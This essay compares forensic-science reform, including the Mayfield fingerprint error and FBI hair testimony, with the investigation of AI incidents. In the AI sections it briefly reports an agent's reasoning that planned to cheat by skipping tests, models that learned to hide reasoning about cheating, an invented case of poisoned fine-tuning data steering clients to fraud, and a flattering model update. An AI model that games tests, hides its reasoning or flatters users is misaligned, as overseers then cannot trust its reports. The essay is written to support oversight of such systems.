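# Forensic Science Reform and Public Bodies to Investigate AI Incidents

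## What forensic laboratories and AI incident investigators do

Forensic science is the use of scientific methods to answer questions of fact, such as whose fingerprint is on a door, what drug is in a bag or which gun fired a bullet. Its findings go to police, courts and other public authorities. The investigation of AI incidents is a much newer activity with a similar purpose. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did, and investigators try to reconstruct what the system did and find the cause. In both fields, specialists interpret material that most people cannot, and others act on their findings. Both fields therefore have to establish who should carry out the examination and why anyone should believe the result. Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem for decades, while AI investigators have only begun to face it.

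*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident now in use and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly led to harm. The wider definition suits investigators better because a near miss can leave the same kinds of evidence as a disaster.

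### From crime scene to courtroom

Physical evidence usually passes through several people's hands before a court hears about it. Many large American cities have specialist units, made up mostly of sworn police officers, to find and collect it, while in a small town a patrol officer may do this, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 study that Congress requested. From then on, a written record called the chain of custody lists everyone who has handled the item, so that a court can rule out tampering or a mix-up.

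At the laboratory, the item goes to an examiner, who interprets evidence and reports a finding. (The term also fits someone who examines an AI system's records.) Some of the work is chemistry. A third of requests to US public crime laboratories are to identify drugs, and instruments do much of that work. Other work is comparison. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged partial print from the scene with a clean print from a known person, looks for ridge details that agree or differ, and decides whether the same finger could have left both. This relies on the examiner's eye and judgment, which is why so much of the trouble in forensic science has come from the comparison disciplines.

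The examiner then writes a report for the police or prosecutors who asked for the work. Often a second qualified person checks the notes and data before the report goes out. In 2020, 78% of laboratories reviewed all their casework this way, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023). If the case reaches trial, the examiner may have to testify and explain the result to a jury.

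Brooks counted 326 publicly funded forensic laboratories and laboratory systems in the United States, with about 15,600 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2020, 62% of them examiners. State governments employed 43% of the staff, cities 20%, counties 19% and the federal government 17%. Most of the laboratories are divisions of law enforcement agencies. In Illinois, for example, the state laboratory system belongs to the State Police, and the National Academies reported that 98% of its completed casework was for local and county police. Many examiners work outside laboratories. A 2004 study found that two-thirds of fingerprint identifications took place outside traditional crime laboratories, often in police identification units, where the examiner may be an officer with no scientific training. The organisation that wants the analysis therefore often also pays for it and employs the examiner.

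### A clinic loses its booking records

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Suppose a clinic uses one to manage appointments, and one morning the receptionist finds the booking records gone. An investigator has to work out what happened, why it happened, and how certain both answers are. Crime laboratories face the same questions, but a fingerprint examiner can usually leave the "why" to detectives and the jury, whereas an AI incident investigator has to answer it because the cause is what people most want to know.

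Establishing what happened is the easiest part, provided the records survive. The main record is the transcript, the stored record of an AI system's inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs in one run. The clinic's transcript would hold the receptionist's request (say, "clear out the old cancelled bookings"), the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the agent, and then the agent's reasoning, the delete command and the database's reply. Investigators can check the transcript against system logs. The database keeps its own log, so an entry showing a deletion at 2:14 a.m. under the agent's account is evidence recorded independently of the model. The log might also show that a human colleague was using the same account.

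*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how quickly it disappears, as investigators of ordinary computer crime already do. The contents of the chips' memory while the model runs are among the first things to go, along with the exact text the model receives at each step, which is lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. Stored logs last longer, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data last longest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored. If the clinic's agent had corrupted a few bookings a day and nobody noticed for six weeks, investigators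 might have little left to examine.

For the question of why, Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from the pilot's error back to the airline's habits. They look for causes in three places:

- **System factors** are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, the training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, meaning the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
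- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion: how the user worded the task, which tools and permissions the agent had, and what information it met, including any malicious instructions that an attacker had planted there.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in handling the task. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly among its options, or carries out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the term as a label for observable flaws and do not assume a human-like mind behind them.

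At the clinic, all three could be true at once. The agent had permission to delete anything, though it only needed to edit. The scaffolding cut off a long warning from the database before the model received it. And the agent mistook the live records for a backup copy. Each problem calls for a different repair by a different party. An investigator who stopped at the agent's mistake would miss that the clinic can narrow the permissions and the software company can fix the scaffolding.

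The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, can be very revealing evidence, but it needs corroboration, as a suspect's own account does. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite research in which the written reasoning did not match the process behind the answer, and research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating and some models learned to hide it. A line such as "this looks like the backup copy" is therefore not enough on its own to establish why a model acted as it did.

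Records also leave out most of what people did. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve a system's organisational context as well as its technical context: design changes after launch, documented safeguards, and who had to approve what. Staff interviews fill gaps in these files, such as who at the clinic or its supplier gave the agent the right to delete records, and whether anyone objected.

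One way to test a finding is to rebuild the situation and run the agent again many times. If it wipes the records in 45 runs out of 50 with the receptionist's vague request, and in none out of 50 with a precise one, the wording looks like a real cause. For a fair rerun, the examiner needs the complete inputs, the same model version, the same settings (including those that control how random the output is) and the same state of the database. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the provider may have since updated or retired the model, sometimes without announcement, so the system that did the harm may no longer exist. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Without that link, a rerun in which nothing goes wrong proves very little.

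### Access

How far an examiner gets also depends on what the examiner can reach. With *black-box* access, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, the examiner can use the system only through its normal interface, as a customer does, by sending inputs and reading outputs. *Grey-box* access adds the records of the deployment, such as logs, prompts and tool calls, and is the usual position of a business that runs another company's model. *White-box* access reaches the internals: the weights, the training data and the training set-up. An examiner with this access can compare the weights with those of an earlier version, inspect the activity inside the model as it processes the clinic's request, or look for the training examples behind a behaviour. (A "black-box study" in forensic science is something else, a measurement of how often examiners are right on samples with known answers.)

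Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and reports this with high confidence. The firm has its logs and can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's files does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The outside regulator can show that the harmful pattern is systematic but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs, so its conclusion is low-confidence.

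Outside checks are difficult because the provider tends to hold the evidence that best explains an incident, and it has a great deal to lose from some of the possible answers. The people who notice the harm are often outside the provider. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The confidence grades also need some caution. They come from a made-up case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. White-box methods give indications, which are often approximate. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had every record and full access to the model, but its explanation was still a hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own,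 may have combined to cause the problem. Good access lets an examiner test more things, but it doesn't measure how often the examiner is right. Forensic science has had to build separate checks for that.

### Checking the examiner

*Accreditation* is an outside body's certificate that a laboratory follows a written quality standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Assessors review the laboratory's policies and procedures and return periodically. Brooks found that 90% of US public crime laboratories were accredited in at least one discipline in 2020.

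A *proficiency test* gives examiners samples whose true answer the tester knows. In a *declared test*, the usual kind, examiners know they are being tested. A *blind test* is disguised as ordinary casework. In 2020, about 98% of the laboratories used declared tests and 11% used blind ones. The gap matters because people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested.

*Contextual bias* occurs when information irrelevant to the evidence, such as news that the suspect has confessed, affects an examiner's judgment. The clinic's investigator would run the same risk if, before opening the transcript, they heard from the software company that the receptionist was to blame.

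*Independence* means that nobody with a stake in the finding controls the examiners' budget, their appointment, the scope of their inquiry or the publication of their results. Examiners can face pressure without being given an order. In a 2005 survey of laboratory directors that the National Academies cite, researchers at the State University of New York at Albany found that only 21% of laboratories had enough staff for their workload, and that pressure to get a particular result rose as casework capacity grew.

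### The question and the cases

Governments are now deciding who should examine AI systems after an incident. How should they staff, test and govern a public body that does this work, and where does the comparison with crime laboratories no longer apply?

This section begins with forensic science, moving from single examiners to whole systems. It starts with the FBI's match of a bombing fingerprint to the wrong man, Brandon Mayfield, and later research on bias in examiners. It then covers the FBI's testimony about hair comparison, the measurement of error rates, and misconduct by analysts in Massachusetts and Colorado, which puts the value of accreditation in doubt. It goes on to Houston, which took its laboratory away from the police and began blind testing; Washington, D.C. and Queensland, where laboratories outside police control failed anyway; and England and Wales, which closed their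 national forensic laboratory. The section then turns to the AI investigations of 2026, starting with the outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed by the inquiries that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute made into their own tests. It ends with the public bodies that already have some power to investigate and the design of a new one.

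## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error and bias in examiners

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from a terrorist bombing in Spain. Three experienced FBI examiners had agreed on the match, and so had an outside expert appointed by the court to check their work. More is known about this error than about almost any other in forensic science, because the US Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, interviewed about 70 people and had experts examine the prints ridge by ridge.

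### The print on the blue bag

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a report published in 2006, begins on 11 March 2004, when bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. They judged two of the fingerprints on the bag good enough to use and sent images to the FBI through Interpol. The error involved one of these, Latent Fingerprint 17. Examiners call a mark left on an object a *latent print* and the clean print they compare it with a *known print*.

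On 15 March Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched for the print in databases covering more than 47 million people. He marked seven features on the image, each a place where a ridge ended or split in two, and the computer listed the prints with the most similar arrangement. An examiner then decides whether any of them is a match. Mayfield was fourth on the list of 20. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985, on a charge that did not lead to a conviction. Green concluded that Mayfield's left index finger had made the print, and stopped comparing the other candidates. Green said he knew Mayfield only by an identification number at that point, and the investigators found no record showing otherwise.

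FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, assigned this to John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew Green's conclusion and confirmed it on 19 March. Wieners also looked at the prints and agreed, although the upper left part of the latent print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger and had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed this part to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. Two more examiners in the unit also noticed differences, but neither finished the comparison or pursued the matter.

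FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock the same day. They learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was from Egypt, and that he had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They secretly searched his home and office and found nothing connecting him to Madrid. His passport had expired and there was no record of recent travel. One agent remarked that if he was guilty he was "one cool customer".

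The Spanish police had doubts from the beginning, and on 13 April they reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Within two days the FBI Laboratory said it was absolutely confident of the match, without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but the upper left part troubled them as well. They agreed to look again, and Wieners came home expecting them to change their minds.

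Then journalists started asking about an American suspect. Fearing that Mayfield would flee, the FBI arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone a US court can detain because their testimony matters to a case. On 17 May the judge ordered an independent check, and Mayfield's lawyers picked Kenneth Moses, a veteran of the San Francisco police laboratory, from three names the FBI Laboratory had suggested. Two days later Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. He had found 16 corresponding features, though he called the comparison "quite difficult".

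On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose name was on documents found in the ruins of a flat where several suspects had blown themselves up. His right middle finger matched the latent print, including the upper left part, and his thumb matched the other usable print on the bag. Wieners said that his "heart sank" when he saw it.

The FBI still took weeks to accept the answer. Prosecutors asked for Mayfield's release on 20 May but told the judge that they still believed the print was his. On 24 May, after an overnight session, the laboratory withdrew the match and declared the print of "no value", meaning too poor to identify anyone. It did not agree that the print was Daoud's until June, after another meeting in Madrid. Green told the investigators that nothing in the overnight session had convinced him he had made a mistake.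 Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

### How the examiners went wrong

The FBI first blamed the quality of the digital image and its lack of access to the bag, but the Inspector General rejected both explanations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that the error began with a coincidental similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Green had charted 15 features that the latent print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share, and other FBI examiners later used 10 of the same features to identify Daoud.

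Searching a huge database makes such coincidences more likely, because the program looks for the closest resemblance. If the person who left the print isn't in the database, as Daoud wasn't, the search returns the people most likely to be mistaken for him. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications by certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them, and that all but one had started from a computer search.

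That leaves five features that Daoud's finger did not have. The Inspector General concluded that Green had found these by reasoning backwards, seeing something on Mayfield's clean print and then seeing it in the blurred latent one. The changes Green made to his own markings show the same process. He had marked seven features for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print, and afterwards he changed five of them. He changed three splits to ridge endings and one ending to a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. All five changes brought his markings closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's prints later showed that four of the five original markings had been right. Green told the investigators that he routinely ignored his search markings once he began a comparison, and no FBI rule required him to record what he had seen first.

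The examiners treated the smallest details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges, in the same way, counting those that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributing the others to distortion. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appear on a rolled print that the US Army took from Mayfield and not on a flat print of the same finger from the same day. None of these small details corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Under the discipline's rules, one difference without a valid explanation is enough to rule out a match. The examiners were just as lenient with the upper left part, which they explained as a separate touch. That explanation required a series of coincidences, and the ridges flowed smoothly across the supposed join.

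It is less clear how much harm the verification did. In June 2004 the FBI invited seven outside fingerprint experts to review the error, and several of them thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own examination of the prints. He also said he had not had to settle any disputes between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. The Inspector General nevertheless found too little evidence to name verification as a cause. Massey had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, and Moses, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues, had reached the same wrong answer.

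The comparison with Moses is weaker than it looks because, although he was outside the FBI's chain of command, he knew its conclusion before he started. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A court or regulator that hires an outside expert to review an investigation can easily repeat the mistake by handing over the finding along with the evidence.

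Mayfield's religion played no part in the original match, since the examiners did not know of it. They knew by the time the Spanish objected, and Wieners conceded that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertising. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and to the laboratory's overconfidence, but concluded that Mayfield's religion and his legal work had probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider. Agents had learned of both by investigating him because of the match.

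### Experiments on working examiners

One case cannot show whether examiners are generally open to this kind of influence. Itiel Dror, a cognitive psychologist then at the University of Southampton, had already found that students were more likely to call two prints a match after seeing emotional material, but only when the prints were ambiguous. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) then tested professional examiners in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, using Mayfield's case as the misleading context.

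The researchers recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed to be tested at some point in the following 12 months without being told when. For each expert, the researchers found in the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could take as much time as they wanted and use their usual equipment, and they were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

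One of the five examiners again called the pair a match. Three now said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. Four of the five had therefore contradicted their own earlier judgment of the same prints.

The National Institute of Justice's *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions* acknowledges that five experts is a tiny sample, but notes that this was the first such study under the real working conditions of the criminal justice system. Dror and colleagues had already argued that if they had tested 50 experts and none of the other 45 had changed their minds, 4 of the 50 still would have, and that even one expert in five changing their mind would be serious in a system that sends people to prison.

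A harder problem is that the experiment had no control group. Some examiners would probably change their minds about a difficult print after five years even without a misleading story, and the experiment can't separate that inconsistency from the story's effect. The story was also unusually strong, since it amounted to telling the experts the answer. The results therefore show that context can overturn an expert's judgment, but not how often it does so in normal work.

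In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian, a DNA specialist at Boise State University, published a test of bias in DNA analysis. DNA analysis is nearly immune to bias when a sample comes from one person, but with a mixture from several people, the analyst has to judge which signals belong together and which are noise. Dror and Hampikian used a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia in which one of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. The state's analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that one of the men he named could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the case details, to 17 analysts at another accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original finding.

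The two laboratories may have reached different answers simply because they had different rules for reading mixtures. The 17 analysts also disagreed with each other although none of them knew the story of the case, so some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the task. But knowing the story can influence analysts most when the task is difficult.

In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, a US organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, published a systematic review of 29 studies of bias across 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced examiners' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for this effect. Knowing an earlier examiner's decision influenced conclusions in all 4 studies that tested for that. Most of the studies were small.

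Bias does not always push examiners towards the answer they have heard. In a 2009 experiment on verification, researchers compared fingerprint specialists who had no background information with others who had seen a colleague's conclusion, which one group was told came from an internationally known expert. The specialists who had seen the conclusion made fewer definite decisions than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. Knowing the earlier answer seems to have made them cautious. Such caution spares innocent people but leaves some true matches unreported, and it was still a bias because the examiners were responding to something other than the prints.

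### Recording the first look

The most direct remedy for backward reasoning is to control the order in which an examiner learns things. *Sequential unmasking* gives examiners case information in a fixed order and has them record their judgment before each new piece. Dan Krane, a biologist, and colleagues proposed it for DNA work in 2008. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample, writes down which signals are real and how many people seem to have contributed, and only then sees the suspect's profile.

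Dror and several co-authors adapted the method in 2015 for fingerprints and other comparisons. Their version lets examiners revise their first analysis after seeing the known print, because a clean print sometimes reveals something they had missed, but it limits such changes and requires all of them to be recorded. In the Mayfield case, a reviewer would have seen from that record that the examiner had changed five of his seven starting points, each time towards a match with Mayfield.

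The expanded form, which Dror and Jeff Kukucka published in 2021, covers decisions that involve no comparison, such as reading a crime scene or a computer's files. The examiner first forms an impression of the raw evidence. Someone then ranks the remaining information by how strongly it might bias the examiner and how objective and relevant to the question it is, and releases it in that order.

This version suits AI incidents, which usually have no known print to compare the evidence with. At the clinic whose agent deleted the booking records, the investigator could first work out the sequence of events from the database log and write it down, then read the agent's chain of thought, and read the software company's explanation last. The investigator has to read the chain of thought eventually because it is relevant, but it gives a fluent account of why everything happened, and an investigator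 who reads it first may have trouble interpreting the log any other way. The same concern applies to AI tools that read transcripts for an investigator.

The FBI adopted a procedure of this kind after the Mayfield case. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), its examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. They had to mark any new feature they noticed during the comparison on a second photograph, leaving the first unchanged. They did not have to give less weight to features noticed late, but they were trained to be careful with them.

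### Checking without knowing the answer

In *blind verification*, the second examiner repeats the work without knowing what the first one concluded. This is hard to do in a laboratory that verifies only its matches, because any request for verification reveals that the first examiner found a match. An FBI review team proposed hiding the real work among decoy prints, with difficult non-matches in up to 10% of the packages, and the Inspector General supported the idea with some changes. Wieners and several examiners tried to make convincing decoys and found it took too much time.

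The FBI settled for a cheaper method, requiring blind verification whenever an examiner reached a conclusion about only one print in a case. Because this applied to matches, exclusions and "inconclusive" findings, a request for verification no longer implied a match. Single matches, the riskiest kind, received both ordinary and blind verification. A supervisor chose the blind verifier from another team and supplied an unmarked photograph that did not indicate whether the candidate had come from a database search. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from these materials.

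The examiners also said they had all had at least a few disagreements with a colleague, which had been extremely rare in 2004. This is encouraging, but it comes from interviews with the laboratory's own staff and does not measure whether accuracy improved. Most cases with several matches still went to a verifier who knew the first examiner's result. Examiners who disagreed also had to "trade papers" and discuss the disagreement before going to a manager. The Inspector General had warned that this could end with one examiner persuading the other. The FBI kept the discussion but agreed to record all disagreements of this kind in the case file.

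The laboratory also reviewed its old work and found 205 identifications from June 1999 to September 2004 that, like Mayfield's, rested on a single print and a database search. Other checks already covered 31 of them. The laboratory re-examined the remaining 174 with blind verification and confirmed every one. Errors like Mayfield's therefore seem to have been uncommon. But even if the re-examination would have caught every mistake, finding none in 174 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%, and the people checking were FBI examiners trained in the same method. Studies that measured error rates using prints with known answers came later.

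A check can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. After the Mayfield error, the Justice Department began sending the FBI Laboratory a monthly list of prisoners due for execution, so that examiners could recheck any fingerprint evidence against them. The lists stopped in February 2008. The Inspector General found that the employee who prepared them had gone on leave, nobody had taken over, and the lists had not resumed when she returned. The FBI eventually reviewed the cases of the 144 prisoners executed during the gap and found no errors in the fingerprint work.

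### What examiners need to know

Many examiners object that they can't work without background information, and they are partly right. How a print looks depends on the surface, the chemicals used to bring it out and how it was photographed. One FBI unit chief cited missing information of this sort as a reason for calling the Madrid print worthless. One of the examiners, Wieners, had requested details of the surface and the processing on 16 March, and the Spanish police sent a description of the bag and the method five days later. The description went to the FBI's Counterterrorism Division, which apparently never passed it on. The laboratory therefore lacked facts it needed, while information about Mayfield's religion and clients reached it easily.

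A *case manager* can deal with both problems. This qualified person talks to the detectives, knows the whole case, helps decide which items to test and passes on only what the examiner needs for each step. In the Mayfield case, a manager could have asked for the description of the bag and withheld the information about Mayfield's clients. The main difficulty is staffing. A large laboratory can divide the roles between people it already has, but in a police identification unit with two or three examiners, the person who knows the case may be the only one available to examine the print. Such units can at least record the first analysis before opening the rest of the file, which takes no extra staff.

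Someone also has to decide what counts as relevant, and they can get it wrong. Evidence from outside the print is sometimes good. The Spanish police found it strange that an American's fingerprint should appear among the traces of a group of local Moroccans, and this may have helped them resist the FBI's mistaken identification. But a detective or a jury can weigh the oddity of an American suspect without a fingerprint examiner's help. If the examiner has already let it influence the comparison, the court counts the same fact twice, once as background and once hidden in the fingerprint result.

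The profession also responded with indignation. In 2007 Martin Leadbetter, the chairman of the Fingerprint Society, wrote that examiners who let stories and gory images sway them were either incapable of the job or so immature that they should look for work at Disneyland. In Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dror compares the claim that human judgment is totally objective to saying that the Earth is flat. In 2006 he and his co-authors had been careful not to accuse anyone of negligence, and they pointed out that one of their five experts had not changed their judgment.

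The belief that good examiners can ignore irrelevant information has persisted. Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries and reported in 2017 that examiners were more willing to see bias as a problem for their field than for their own work, and that many thought they could avoid it through willpower. The five experts in the 2006 experiment had been asked to ignore irrelevant information, but four of them still changed their answers.

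## FBI hair testimony and the measurement of error rates

The examiners in the Mayfield case misread a fingerprint. Examiners can also describe evidence correctly but mislead a court about how much it proves, as the FBI's hair examiners did for decades. The Justice Department's eventual review of their testimony added to doubts about the accuracy of examiners in every discipline, because hardly anyone had measured how often they were right.

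### What a microscope can show about a hair

Before DNA testing of hair became routine around 2000, examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a comparison microscope, which shows two specimens side by side. They looked at features such as colour, the arrangement of the pigment and the structure of the core. A clear difference suggested that the hair came from someone else. If the features agreed, the suspect remained a possible source.

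The significance of a match between two hairs depends on how many other people have hair that looks the same, and nobody knows that number. The National Academies noted in 2009 that there were no accepted statistics on how common particular hair features are, and no uniform rule on how many features had to agree for a match. An examiner could truthfully say only that the hair might have come from the suspect or from any of an unknown number of other people.

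In 1980, prosecutors in Washington, D.C., tried Santae Tribble, a teenager, for the murder of a man shot on his own front porch. Their evidence was a police informant's word and 13 hairs from a stocking mask that the killer threw away nearby. Several witnesses placed Tribble at his mother's home in Maryland. According to *Bad Hair*, an article from the University of Virginia's law school, the FBI examiner testified that the hairs "matched in all microscopic characteristics" with Tribble's, and that he had seen two people's hair with the same characteristics "only on very rare occasions". In his closing speech, the prosecutor put the odds that the hair was someone else's at "one chance, perhaps for all we know, in 10 million".

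The examiner's first statement described what he saw. His second was about how rare such hair is, and he had only his memory of past cases to support it. The prosecutor's figure had no basis. Tribble served 23 years. In 2012, DNA tests showed that the hairs came from three other people and a dog, so even the examiner's description was unreliable.

Investigators of AI incidents can similarly overstate the evidence by treating a model's written reasoning as proof of what it believed. Anthropic has already withdrawn a claim about what one of its models believed.

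### The review of old testimony

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests cleared Tribble and two other men whom FBI hair testimony had helped to convict. The Justice Department and the FBI then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* describes the review process. The four parties first agreed on which statements by an examiner the science supported and which went too far. The FBI and the two defence groups then reviewed the material independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements, and the Justice Department had to notify the defendants or their lawyers.

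Wisconsin Watch (2017) lists the statements that broke the agreed limits. Some examiners claimed or implied that a hair came from one person and nobody else. Others gave a probability that it came from the suspect. Others cited the number of hairs they or the laboratory had examined, but this experience can't replace the missing statistics, because an examiner may have looked at thousands of hairs without learning which matches were wrong.

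By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. In 268 of them an examiner gave trial testimony that helped incriminate the defendant, and that testimony included erroneous statements in 257 (96%). At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases* reports that nine of the 35 had already been executed. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair examiners had overstated matches in ways that favoured the prosecution.

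The 96% figure measures overstated testimony, not wrong matches or innocent defendants, since many juries had other evidence. Evidence can be overstated even when the conclusion is correct. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* describes the trial of Roger Coleman, whom Virginia executed in 1992. The prosecutor told the jury it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone else would have hair consistent with the hair in evidence, although the expert had compared it only with Coleman's. DNA tests in 2006 pointed to Coleman's guilt, but the claim about the hair was still baseless, and checking whether the jury had convicted the right man would not have revealed that.

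Because 26 of 28 FBI examiners made the same kind of mistake, the likely cause is their training and what their laboratory allowed. The errors probably extend beyond the FBI's own examiners, because the FBI also trained many state examiners. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge overturned the conviction of George Perrot, partly because the FBI had acknowledged errors in its hair analysis.

### Testing judgment from the outside

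In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers, what more could be done to make forensic evidence reliable. PCAST answered in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which covers methods that compare the features of two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets, hairs and shoeprints. Some of these methods have steps defined precisely enough for a machine to follow, and scientists can check each step separately. Others rely on an examiner to choose the features and decide how similar they must be to count as a match, and nobody can check those steps because they happen in the examiner's head.

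PCAST accepted only black-box studies as proof for methods of this kind. In these studies, many examiners judge many pairs of samples with known answers. PCAST said that the pairs should resemble real casework and that one answer should not give clues to another. More than one group should run such a study, and none of them should have a stake in the result. PCAST called an examiner's statement that two samples are indistinguishable "scientifically meaningless" unless the method's error rate has been measured, and it said that experience, accreditation and codes of ethics could not replace that measurement.

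Research on hair comparison shows how a badly designed test can make a method look more accurate than it is. In a 1974 study the Justice Department still relied on in 2016, an examiner made 370,230 comparisons between hairs from different people and found only nine pairs that he could not tell apart. But he knew that no two hairs came from the same head, so he could keep looking until he found a difference. In 1978 the same researcher gave three trainees one hair each and asked them to find its match among hairs from 100 people. They reported six matches, of which three were wrong. Two Canadian examiners who repeated the first design in 1990 reported no false matches, but examiners who rarely declare a match will rarely declare a false one, and of 15 pairs from the same head, both examiners recognised only two.

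The FBI's own scientists produced better evidence in 2002, when they used DNA to recheck hairs from old cases. Of 80 hairs that examiners had called microscopically indistinguishable from a known person's, 9 (11%) came from someone else. The Justice Department rightly pointed out that this is not a *false positive rate*, the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly call a match, because the study did not record how many non-matching hairs examiners had correctly excluded. But PCAST considered the 11% far more important than the false positive rate because it is the share of reported matches that were false.

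A method's false positive rate can differ widely from the share of its reported matches that are wrong. Suppose a method finds every true match and wrongly matches 1 in 100 pairs that come from different sources. If half the suspects that police submit are the true source, about 1 in 100 of the reported matches will be wrong. If only 1 suspect in 100 is the true source, about half of the reported matches will be wrong. This is also why searching 47 million people's fingerprints was so dangerous for Mayfield.

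### Fingerprints

Scientists at the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis published the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744 pairs, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they ran each latent print through a search of 58 million known prints, similar to the search that had produced Mayfield's name, and picked one of the closest wrong candidates.

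The examiners declared 6 false matches among 3,628 definite decisions on different-finger pairs, a rate of 0.17% or 1 in 604. Five examiners made all six mistakes. Examiners made the opposite error much more often, wrongly excluding the true source in 7.5% of same-finger comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

A second study, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false matches among 995 definite decisions, or 4.2%. In 35 of the 42, the examiner seemed to have made a clerical error, and without these the rate would fall to 0.7%. PCAST counted them because it held that researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results. It advised courts to tell jurors that the false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second. The rate could be even higher in real cases, because the examiners in both studies knew they were being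 tested.

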